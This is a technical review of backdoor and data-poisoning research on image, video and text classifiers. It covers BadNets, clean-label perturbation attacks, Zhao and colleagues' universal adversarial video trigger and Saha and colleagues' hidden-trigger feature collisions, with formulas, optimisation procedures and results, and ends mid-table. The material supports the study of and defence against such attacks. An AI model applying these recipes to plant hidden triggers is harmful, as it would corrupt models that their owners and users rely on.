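# Hidden-trigger and clean-label backdoor attacks: Saha et al., Zhao et al., Chen and Dai, and what carries over to reinforcement learning

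## How a backdoor is planted through training data

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a secret rule, also called a trojan, during training. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker wants. The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

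*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six ways an attacker can plant a backdoor, including through tampered software libraries, outsourced training, pretrained models and data collection. Much of the research concerns data collection, because developers gather training data from the web or from volunteers and cannot check every item.

Three works from 2020 respond to the backdoor recipe that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced in *BadNets*. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, attack image classifiers with poisoned images that never show the trigger. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, attack video classifiers with correctly labelled clips. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification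 Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, present a defence that filters poisoned texts out of a training set.

### The BadNets recipe

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied photographs of stop signs (the source class) and pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy. They then changed the copies' labels to "speed limit" (the target class), added them to the training set, and trained the network.

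The pasting is simple arithmetic, which Saha and colleagues write as follows:

patched image = image × (1 − mask) + trigger × mask

The mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the sticker goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the image keeps its original pixels where the mask is 0 and takes the trigger's pixels where it is 1. The attacker can move the sticker by changing which positions in the mask hold a 1.

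Ordinary training on this data is enough to plant the backdoor. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. The clean stop signs are still in the set with the label "stop", so classifying every stop sign as a speed limit would raise the error. The sticker reliably separates the clean signs from the stickered ones labelled as speed limits, so a network that responds to it gets both groups right. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer of the trained network that were active only when the sticker was in the picture.

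The attacker wants the network to give triggered inputs the attacker's label without losing accuracy on clean inputs, because a buyer will test it on held-out images and reject it if it scores badly. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers.

| Trigger | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None (honestly trained network) | – | 90.0% |
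| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The yellow square and the flower meet both goals. The bomb does less well on the second. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a larger drop than in the average across classes, and a buyer who checked each class might have noticed it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

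In an easier test on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The network gave at most 0.09% of triggered images a label other than the attacker's, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, the smallest share plotted.

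A held-out test set contains no triggers, so a good score on it is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Gao and colleagues point out that older poisoning attacks, by contrast, are meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, which makes them noticeable.

### Measuring success and dose

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as a conditional probability:

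attack success rate = P( f(T(x)) = target, given that y ≠ target )

Here x is a test input, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and f the trained model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, omits the condition from its formula. Without it, a trigger with no effect would score close to 10% on a test set with ten equal classes, because the model classifies the target class correctly. In their two-class experiments, Saha and colleagues report a different measure, the model's accuracy on patched source images, so a low figure means a successful attack.

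Papers calculate poisoning rates in different ways. Abbasi and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set. Papers on correctly labelled poison often divide by the size of the target class, because all the poisoned examples are in that class. In the main experiment of Saha and colleagues, 100 poisoned images join 800 clean images of the target class and 800 of the source class. They describe this as about 12.5% of the target data, though it is about 6% of the whole training set. The difference between the two rates grows with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues poison 30% of one class in a 101-class video dataset, which would be roughly 0.3% of the whole dataset if the classes were equal in size.

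Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the percentage of poisoned data is fixed, so the percentage alone can mislead.

### What a person checking the data would see

A reviewer checking the images labeled "speed limit" after a BadNets attack would find some stop signs with a yellow square stuck on. Both the wrong label and the trigger, the yellow square, are easy to see. This is a dirty-label attack, meaning that a person would call the labels on the poisoned examples wrong.

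Such mistakes are fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images they knew were clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how badly each one fitted its label. The training set contained 100 poisoned images, and about 20 of them were among the 300 worst fits. A reviewer who checked only those 300 would have missed most of the poisoned images but found enough to justify checking further.

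In a clean-label attack, a reviewer checking the training data finds only speed-limit signs under "speed limit", though some may have the trigger, a yellow square, in the corner. Every hidden-trigger attack is also a clean-label attack because its labels are correct, but none of its training images show the yellow square. The attacker first reveals it as a sticker on a real stop sign, after the model is in use.

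These definitions depend on what a person looking at the image would accept, and some published attacks do not meet them. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several "clean-label" methods and found obvious distortions. One method had made a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools label it. This restriction makes a backdoor harder to plant. If the yellow square appears only on genuine speed-limit signs, the network can classify those images from the sign itself, and little in training pushes it to rely on the square. Clean-label attackers usually need more poisoned examples, and the successful ones also change the rest of the image.

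### Feature space and small perturbations

Each layer of an image network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer makes its decision from the final list. The numbers in that list can be used as coordinates, which place each image at a point in feature space. Images that the network treats alike lie close together in this space, even if they look different to a person. The last layer draws boundaries between groups of points.

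An attacker can exploit the difference between what a person sees in an image and what the network computes from it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated from the network's gradients, that greatly alters the network's response. Attackers limit the change with a perturbation bound, epsilon, which is the most that any pixel's value may differ from the original on a scale of 0 to 255. Saha and colleagues mostly use an epsilon of 16, so a pixel with the value 120 has to stay between 104 and 136.

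The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent, which repeats one update many times:

new image = project( current image + step size × sign of the gradient )

The gradient shows which direction to nudge each pixel to raise the network's error. After each nudge, the projection resets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the method arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. An attacker who wants an image to land near a chosen point in feature space uses the same loop, but nudges the pixels to reduce the distance to that point. Saha and colleagues use the loop this way, while Turner and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it to make an image's real content harder to learn from.

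Outside poisoning research, people mostly know adversarial perturbations as attacks on finished models. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these attacks from backdoors by whether the network was trained honestly. A test-time perturbation exploits the weaknesses of an honestly trained network, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works. An attacker who has corrupted the training can use almost any sticker as the trigger.

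### What attacker and defender can reach

BadNets, as Gu and colleagues first described it, assumes that the attacker controls training. The user either pays an outside company to train a model or downloads a finished one, and the malicious trainer can change the data, labels and training settings, or even set the weights by hand. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size to get training to converge, which someone who can only add images to a public dataset could not do. But later papers, including Saha and colleagues' paper, present BadNets as an attack through data alone.

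Even the weaker attacker can plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned samples. How the victim obtains the model determines what the attacker and defender can each do.

| Victim's situation | Attacker can reach | Defender can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a whole network from scratch | Some training examples, perhaps their labels | All the training data, the training process and the model |
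| Tunes only the last layer of a pretrained network | Some tuning examples and, if the pretrained network is public, its exact feature space | The tuning data and the model, but often not the data behind the pretrained part |
| Downloads a finished model or pays for training | Data, labels, settings and weights, but not the user's private test set | The model and the user's own test data, but not the poisoned data |

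Saha and colleagues' main experiments belong in the second row. Their victim takes AlexNet, an image network from 2012, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer on data that includes the poison. Because the frozen layers don't change, the attacker can compute in advance where each poisoned image will lie in feature space. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker can only guess at the feature space that will result.

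The attack by Zhao and colleagues falls between the first two rows. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and has the training data, but does not know the other training settings. One of their two victims fine-tunes a pretrained video network, and the other trains a new sequence model on top of a fixed image network.

Chen and Dai assume an attacker who can alter some of the training texts but does not know the model's architecture or training algorithm. They assume the defender has the trained model and the contaminated dataset, but no trusted data (examples known to be free of poison) and no information about the trigger or the target class.

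NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from data that outsiders sent them. NIST does not report a planted trigger in any of them.

A backdoor in a downloaded model can also survive some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor for US signs, kept its image-processing layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while an equivalent network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they first multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

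A buyer in this position cannot search the training data for poison. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, therefore concentrated on inspecting models after training. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found detection feasible in many settings, but concluded that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model's normal performance.

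## Correct labels with a visible trigger: Turner et al. and Zhao et al.

The simplest clean-label attack applies the BadNets method only to images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They pasted a three-pixel-wide black-and-white square in the corner of some images of one class, left the labels unchanged and trained a network. They repeated this for each of the other classes.

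The attack mostly failed. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The ordinary dirty-label attack needed about 75 images, or 0.15% of the whole training set.

### Why the network ignores a plain trigger

Training changes a network's weights most in response to the examples it gets wrong. The usual loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label, and the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that label's score is proportional to 1 − p. A stamped photograph of an airplane looks much like any other airplane, so p rises towards 1 as the network learns the class from clean photographs. At p = 0.99 the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5, so the image does little to strengthen the link between the square and the label. A stop sign labelled "speed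 limit", by contrast, keeps a high loss until the network responds to the sticker.

A weak link between the square and the label "airplane" is of little use to the attacker. At test time, the network has to classify a photograph of a dog as "airplane" because of the square, even though everything else in the picture indicates a dog. The stamped training images never required the square to override other evidence, because they all showed airplanes and were labeled "airplane".

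An attacker can make up for some of this by poisoning more images. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, describe an earlier clean-label attack by Mauro Barni and colleagues that had to poison more than 30% of the target class to work at all and more than 40% to work well. The choice of pattern also matters. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a fixed checkerboard trigger, derived from a formula without data or a trained model, and reports that stamping it on correctly labelled images works at low poisoning rates. So the failure that Turner and colleagues found applies to arbitrary patterns like their corner square, but may not apply to every fixed pattern.

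### Making the image's own content harder to use

Turner and colleagues kept the arbitrary square and changed the rest of the image. If the network can't easily classify a poisoned airplane from its wings and fuselage, the loss stays high until the network uses the square. The change also has to be small enough that a person still sees an airplane. They tried two ways of making such a change.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers into realistic images. Similar lists give similar images, so moving gradually from one list to another morphs one picture into the other. For an image from the target class and an image from some other class, Turner and colleagues searched for the lists z₁ and z₂ that reproduced the two images most closely. They then generated a blend:

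poisoned image = G( (1 − τ) × z₁ + τ × z₂ )

G is the GAN, and τ sets how far the blend moves towards the wrong class. (The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its figures treat τ = 0 as the original image.) Turner and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2, at which a frog blended towards a horse still looks like a frog. They stamped the square on the blend and kept the label "frog".

The other way is an adversarial perturbation, computed by projected gradient descent and applied to a training image before stamping:

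perturbed image = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the loss of a separate model that the attacker trained. The bound in this case limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images over all their pixel values, and Turner and colleagues set it at 300. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours for each of 1,024 pixels), so a change of that size spread evenly would move each value by about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255. Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on a model that adversarial training had made resistant to such changes. Large perturbations that fool such a model tend to look like features of another class, whereas those that fool an ordinary model look like noise.

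With 75 perturbed images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the ten classes. Plain stamping had no effect with that many images. Larger perturbations worked better. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the work by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, reported more than 70% success on the airplane class with 75 images and two to four times the perturbation bound, against nearly 0% for plain stamping. But a few images began to look mislabelled at twice the bound, and the distortion was obvious at four times, so an attacker who wants the labels to look correct has to accept a weaker attack.

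GAN blending also beat plain stamping, though by less. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each method leaves in the image. The blends tend to be blurry, with few strong features of any class, so a network can classify them from the square while giving it too little weight to override a sharp photograph of a dog. The adversarial images contain features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to output "airplane" despite contrary evidence, as the attack will later require. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, while adding enough to wipe out their content weakened it, which fits this account.

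The loss during training is more direct evidence. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 images of the automobile class and tracked the network's loss on them throughout training. With the square in place, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without the square, the loss on the same images stayed high to the end. The network had learned to recognise the poisoned automobiles almost entirely by the square.

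The poisoning didn't visibly affect accuracy on clean images, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class. The network then relied so completely on the square that it misclassified the whole class when the square was missing.

### What the attack needs in practice

A hard-edged square is easy to spot on such a small image, so Turner and colleagues tried a faint version that shifts the pixel values under it by only 16. The attack then needed about 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class, instead of 75. The attacker can still use the full-strength square at test time, which raised success to nearly 100% wherever the faint square succeeded more than 20% of the time. A reviewer searching the training data may therefore have to find a trigger much fainter than the one the attacker will later use.

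Most developers also crop and flip their training images at random to get more variety from the same data. This made the corner square almost useless, because the crops often cut it off. When Turner and colleagues put a copy in all four corners, the attack worked better than it had without cropping. They suspect that the random changes make the images harder to classify, which makes the network rely more on the square.

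They also tested an attacker with less knowledge, who computed the perturbations on a different type of network trained on a different collection of photographs. This attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than plain stamping.

The filter from the previous section, which ranks training images by how badly they fit their labels, can still flag these images because the attacker deliberately made them hard to classify. But a reviewer who checks one would see a slightly odd airplane labeled "airplane". It would not stand out, because most of the worst-fitting images in the set were ordinary, unaltered photographs.

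### The same attack under harder conditions

CIFAR-10 is a very favourable setting for a clean-label attacker because its images are tiny and its classes are few and large. Zhao and colleagues tested the perturbation version of the attack on four other datasets. In each, they poisoned 30% of one class with a trigger that covered 1% of the image. They attacked ResNet50, a common image network, on the photographs, and I3D, which processes a whole clip at once, on the videos.

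They name four "strict conditions" under which they expect image backdoors to fail:

- inputs with more dimensions, such as video, which adds time
- high resolution, meaning 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32
- a "sparse" dataset, with many classes and few examples of each
- correct labels

The last of these holds in every test below. VOC2012 contains photographs of everyday objects. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips of 101 human actions, according to *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023). VOC2012-10 and UCF-10 each contain ten randomly selected classes from the corresponding dataset. The numbers of poisoned examples are estimates based on class sizes.

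| Dataset | Condition added, according to Zhao and colleagues | Poisoned examples (approx.) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1,500 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sparse | 150 | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | High resolution | 120 | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | Video | 30 | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | All three | 30 | 1.1% |

The attack clearly does badly outside CIFAR-10 and fails on UCF-101, but the table is weaker evidence about which condition causes this. Zhao and colleagues kept the poisoning percentage fixed, so the other datasets had at most a tenth as many poisoned examples as CIFAR-10. They count VOC2012-10 as a test of resolution alone, yet elsewhere in the paper they describe VOC2012, with around 400 images per class, as sparse. The low result there could come from the resolution, the shortage of examples or both. The two video datasets have about the same number of poisoned clips,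 so a shortage of examples is less likely to explain the difference between them. But by Zhao and colleagues' own classification, UCF-101 differs from UCF-10 in resolution as well as in the number of classes.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that existing image backdoors are far less effective on video. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) disputed this. Hammoud and colleagues took five image triggers, including the BadNets patch, copied each into every frame of a clip and changed the clip's label to the target class. On UCF-101, with the same type of network, all five triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean clips did not fall. Image backdoors can therefore work on video. Correct labels may not be the only reason they did worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests, because Hammoud and colleagues also poisoned far more data, 10% of the whole dataset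 against about 0.3%. Neither group tested thirty mislabelled clips in UCF-101, which would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the amount of poisoned data.

### Optimising the trigger on a clean model

Turner and colleagues made the image harder to classify and left the trigger arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation but focused mainly on the trigger. Their attacker first trains a model with the victim's architecture on clean data, then searches for a small patch that makes this model assign videos of every other class to the target class. Zhao and colleagues call the patch a universal adversarial trigger. It is universal because one pattern has to work on all videos, and adversarial because the attacker computes it from the model's gradients.

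The patch is in the bottom right corner of the picture, and its pattern changes from frame to frame. The attacker pastes it on each video with the same mask formula as in BadNets, and looks for the pattern t that minimises the total loss over all the training videos outside the target class:

minimise over t: Σᵢ [ −(1/l) × Σⱼ yⱼ × log hⱼ(x̃ᵢ) ]

Here l is the number of classes, and hⱼ(x̃ᵢ) is the probability that the clean model gives to class j for patched video i. The label y is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so the formula reduces to −(1/l) × log(probability of the target class), summed over the videos. If the clean model still classifies a patched video correctly and gives the target class a probability of 0.01, that video contributes −log 0.01 = 4.6 before the division by l. If the patch raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution drops to 0.1.

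The search starts from a random patch. At each step, the attacker draws ten videos at random from the other classes, pastes the current patch onto them and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch. The attacker then changes the value of every pixel in the patch by one unit in the direction that lowers the loss. The search ends after 2,000 steps.

The attacker next picks some clips of the target class, perturbs them with an epsilon of 16, and then pastes the patch on. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of perturbation. The uniform kind pushes the clean model's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. They call the other kind targeted, which is misleading because the loss they give drives the clip away from its own class but not towards any particular other class. This is in effect Turner and colleagues' perturbation applied to video, and Zhao and colleagues describe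 the same result, a clip with a strong pattern of some other class.

Finally, the attacker adds the poisoned clips, still correctly labeled, to the victim's training set. At test time, the attacker pastes the same patch on any video.

### Results on video

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on UCF-101 with ten different target classes, using a 20 by 20 patch and poisoning 30% of the videos in the target class. The success rate ranged from 70.2% for "horse race" to 91.3% for "playing dhol" and averaged 82%. The baseline, Turner and colleagues' attack with a fixed trigger and the same perturbation, never exceeded 3.8%. Accuracy on clean videos did not noticeably decline.

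They also varied the trigger and the perturbation separately. The table gives the attack success rates on UCF-101 for the target class "apply eye makeup".

| Trigger | No perturbation | Targeted perturbation | Uniform perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern, different in each frame | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Universal adversarial trigger | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |

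Most of the attack's success comes from the optimised universal trigger, which succeeds 61.1% of the time without any perturbation. Adding the perturbation raises this by 16 to 21 points. The perturbation does not help the other two triggers, although on CIFAR-10 it made an arbitrary square work. Results are similar on HMDB-51, a smaller collection of about 7,000 clips in 51 classes, where the universal trigger succeeds 69.2% of the time alone, and 81.0% and 81.7% with each of the two perturbations.

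Widening the patch from 16 to 28 pixels raised the success rate from 61.2% to 93.7%. Zhao and colleagues write that the smaller patch takes up 0.005% of the image, but it covers about 0.5% (256 of 50,176 pixels). They seem to have computed the fraction, 0.005, and added a percent sign.

Random cropping and similar changes to the training clips cut the attack's success rate from 82.2% to 56.3%, a much smaller drop than Turner and colleagues saw with their single corner square. With a patch 30 pixels wide, the method also improved on the baseline for high-resolution photographs from VOC2012.

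Some video systems average the output of an ordinary colour network with that of a second network that receives only optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel has moved between successive frames. Zhao and colleagues pasted the trigger on the colour frames, computed the optical flow from the patched clips and trained both networks. With 70% of the class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the colour network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% on the two together. They attribute the low rate on the flow network to the attacker having optimised the trigger for colour frames and not for flow.

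The attack's success rate stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class. It then fell steeply and was close to zero when the whole class was poisoned. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, poisoning the whole class made the network depend entirely on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their trigger works because it reflects the ordinary features of the target class, which a network can't learn once no clean clips remain. They suggest that the network then learns other features that are more prominent than the trigger. One candidate is the perturbation, which by then covers every training clip of the class but is absent from the attacker's test videos. Poisoning the whole class without the perturbation would have tested this.

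### A learned backdoor or an adversarial patch?

These numbers may overstate the effect of poisoning, because the trigger might fool the victim's model to some degree even if the attacker had never touched the training set. Zhao and colleagues find the trigger by minimising the loss of a model trained on clean data. This is also a way to make an adversarial patch, which is a sticker that makes an unpoisoned model give a chosen answer. A trigger made this way might work on the victim's model too, because that model has the same architecture and, in the I3D experiments, both models start from pretraining on the large video collection Kinetics-400.

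The obvious control is to train a new model on clean data, paste the trigger on test videos and count how many it assigns to the target class. Only success beyond that number is due to the poison. Zhao and colleagues don't report this number in their text or tables. Around the same time, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) included such a check for a different attack, which uses patches cut from adversarial examples, and found that clean classifiers withstood it.

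Some of the results do suggest that the network learned from the poisoned clips. Adding the perturbation, which exists only in the training clips, raised success from 61.1% to 82.2%, so at least those 21 points must come from training. Zhao and colleagues also write that success drops dramatically when they poison less than 20% of the class, which would not happen if the patch worked equally well on clean models.

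Their other statement about low poisoning rates is hard to reconcile with that one. They report 68.1% success after poisoning 0.001% of the dataset, which is impossible as printed because 0.001% of 13,320 clips is about an eighth of one clip. If they made the same mistake as with the patch size, the true rate is 0.1%. They equate 30% of the target class with 0.3% of the dataset, so 0.1% would be 10% of the class, or about ten clips. That is in the range where success had supposedly dropped off. And if ten clips give 68.1% while thirty give 82.2%, the number of poisoned clips matters rather little, as one would expect if the patch accounted for much of the success without any poisoning.

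The remaining results fit best with a mixture. At the same dose, the network learned nothing from a fixed pattern and almost nothing from a random one, so thirty correctly labelled clips are not enough to plant an arbitrary trigger. They seem to be enough to strengthen a pattern that the network already associates with the target class. This would also explain the collapse at 100%, because a network never trained on a clean clip of the class has no such association to strengthen. It would also explain the weak result on optical flow, where the trigger left a trace in the poisoned clips but nobody had optimised that trace to resemble the class.

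Experiments on unpoisoned video models show that the patch explanation is plausible. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a single pattern of colour flicker that made a clean I3D model misclassify 93% of test videos. In *Just One Moment* (2020), a single perturbation added to one frame fooled every model tested more than 80% of the time. But both attacks change whole frames, and any wrong answer counts as a success. It is harder to produce one particular answer out of 101 with a patch that covers less than 1% of the picture, so these figures can't replace the missing control.

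Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, came closer to an answer with still images. Their trigger is also a universal perturbation computed on a clean model, but it is faint and covers the whole image. When they simply added it to correctly labelled images, at 1% of the dataset, the attack's success on handwritten digits averaged 78.7% but was 24.7% for one pair of source and target digits. They suspect that the attack fails where the digits are easy to recognise by their ordinary features, which is the explanation Turner and colleagues gave for plain stamping. When they also optimised the poisoned images, the success of this stronger attack closely followed how well the trigger had worked on the clean model. As a control, they plot the trigger's success without any poisoning beside the results with it, though they don't discuss the size of the gap. Other triggers, including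 the one in *Narcissus* (2022), also use features of the target class and need the same control.

Why the patch works matters a good deal to a defender, though not to the attacker. Removing the poisoned clips and retraining gets rid of whatever the network learned from them but leaves an adversarial patch as effective as before. One filter that Zhao and colleagues tried caught most of their poisoned clips, but they do not report how often the trigger still worked after retraining on the remaining clips.

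## Keeping the trigger out of the training data: Saha et al.

The clips that Zhao and colleagues poisoned all show the patch, so a defender who finds one also learns what the trigger looks like. Saha and colleagues wanted to keep the trigger secret until the attacker uses it. In one pair they tested, the source class is "unicycle" and the target class is "partridge". The poisoned images look like ordinary photographs of partridges, but the trained network tends to classify photographs of unicycles as partridges when the attacker pastes the patch on them.

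A network can learn to respond to a patch that never appears in its training images. This is possible because the network's last layer works only with features, and an attacker can alter a photograph of a partridge so that its features nearly match those of a unicycle photograph with the patch added.

### Feature collisions and Poison Frogs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had used the same idea for a narrower purpose. They wanted a network to misclassify one particular test image, say a photograph of a fish, as a dog. Their attack has no trigger, because they assumed that the attacker can't alter the fish photograph. Instead, the attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes it slightly until its features almost match those of the fish. The two images then collide in feature space:

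poisoned image = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(a)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the features that the network computes for image x just before its final decision, a is the fish image and b is the original dog image. The first term measures how far the features of x are from the fish's, the second measures how far its pixels are from the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. The search alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that moves the pixels back towards the dog's.

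A person would label the result a dog, but a network trained on clean data would classify it as a fish. Training on the poisoned image therefore moves the decision boundary until the image's point in feature space is on the dog side. The real fish is at almost the same point, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different test image each time. One poisoned image was enough every time, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, although the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Here the last layer had 2,048 weights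 and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

They also tried replacing the second term with a fixed limit of 2 on the change to any pixel, and the attack still never failed. Saha and colleagues use this version, with a looser limit and a triggered image in place of the fish:

poisoned image = the z that minimises ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from t

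Here t is a photograph from the target class (a partridge), and s̃ is a photograph from the source class with the trigger pasted on it (a unicycle with the patch). The attacker solves this by projected gradient descent. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same feature-collision principle to speech classification.

### Making the trigger work on new images

Solving this once gives a poisoned partridge image that matches one photograph of a unicycle with the patch in one place. Saha and colleagues point out that the backdoor might work only for that photograph and patch position. An attacker wants the patch to work anywhere on any photograph of a unicycle, including ones taken later.

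They therefore optimise 100 poisoned images together and change what those images have to match at every step. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw 100 photographs of unicycles at random and paste the patch on each in a random position.
2. Pair each poisoned image with a different patched photograph. The program goes through the poisoned images in turn, gives each one the nearest patched photograph in feature space, and removes that photograph from the pool.
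3. Nudge the pixels of every poisoned image to bring its features closer to those of its partner, then apply the pixel limit.

Because the partners keep changing, a poisoned image moves towards the features that patched unicycles in that part of feature space have in common, rather than those of any single unicycle. The one-to-one pairing spreads the poisoned images out. If each were paired with its nearest photograph instead, many might share the same few, leaving most of the patched unicycles without any poison nearby. Saha and colleagues compare the procedure to k-means clustering, which also alternates between assigning points and moving them.

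Saha et al. ran 5,000 steps, which took about five minutes per 100 images on a single graphics card. They made 400 poisoned images for each pair of classes and, in the main experiment, used the 100 that came closest to their partners. They used separate photographs to make the poison, train the victim's classifier and test it, so the reported results are for unicycles the attacker had never worked with.

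### How the boundary moves

An example with made-up numbers shows how correctly labelled images can have this effect. Suppose a network computes only two features. Ordinary unicycles are at (0, 0) and ordinary partridges at (10, 0), so the first feature separates the two classes. The second feature is near zero for most clean images but rises when the patch is present. Pasting the patch on a unicycle moves the image to about (2, 4).

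Suppose also that training draws the straight line that separates the two sets of labelled points by the widest margin. On clean data, this line runs where the first feature equals 5. A unicycle with the patch has a first feature of 2, so the network still classifies it correctly.

The attacker now adds partridges whose pixels have barely changed but whose features have moved from (10, 0) to (3, 4). The old line puts them on the unicycle side, which contradicts their labels, so training has to redraw it. The widest gap is now between (0, 0) and (3, 4). The new line crosses that gap at its midpoint, at a right angle:

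3 × first feature + 4 × second feature = 12.5

The network classifies everything above 12.5 as a partridge.

| Image | Features | Class under the old line | Value for the new line | Class under the new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unicycle | (0, 0) | Unicycle | 0 | Unicycle |
| Ordinary partridge | (10, 0) | Partridge | 30 | Partridge |
| Poisoned partridge | (3, 4) | Unicycle | 25 | Partridge |
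| Unicycle with the patch | (2, 4) | Unicycle | 22 | Partridge |
| Unicycle with the patch, weak response | (1, 2) | Unicycle | 11 | Unicycle |
| Unusual clean unicycle | (2, 2) | Unicycle | 14 | Partridge |

The network now classifies every training image correctly and still misclassifies a typical unicycle with the patch. The last two rows show that the attack fails where the patch has little effect on the features, and that a few odd clean images end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Saha and colleagues plotted the real features for one pair of classes and saw a similar shift. Before the attack, most of the patched source images were on the correct side of the boundary. Afterwards, some, but not all, had crossed it.

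### Results with two classes

In the main experiment, the victim trains only AlexNet's last layer. The experiment used ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 poisoned images and 800 clean ones in each target class. The patch was a 30-by-30-pixel random pattern of coloured blocks, covering less than 2% of a 224-by-224 image, and epsilon was 16.

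| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on source images with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Trained on poisoned data | 98.2% | 43.7% |

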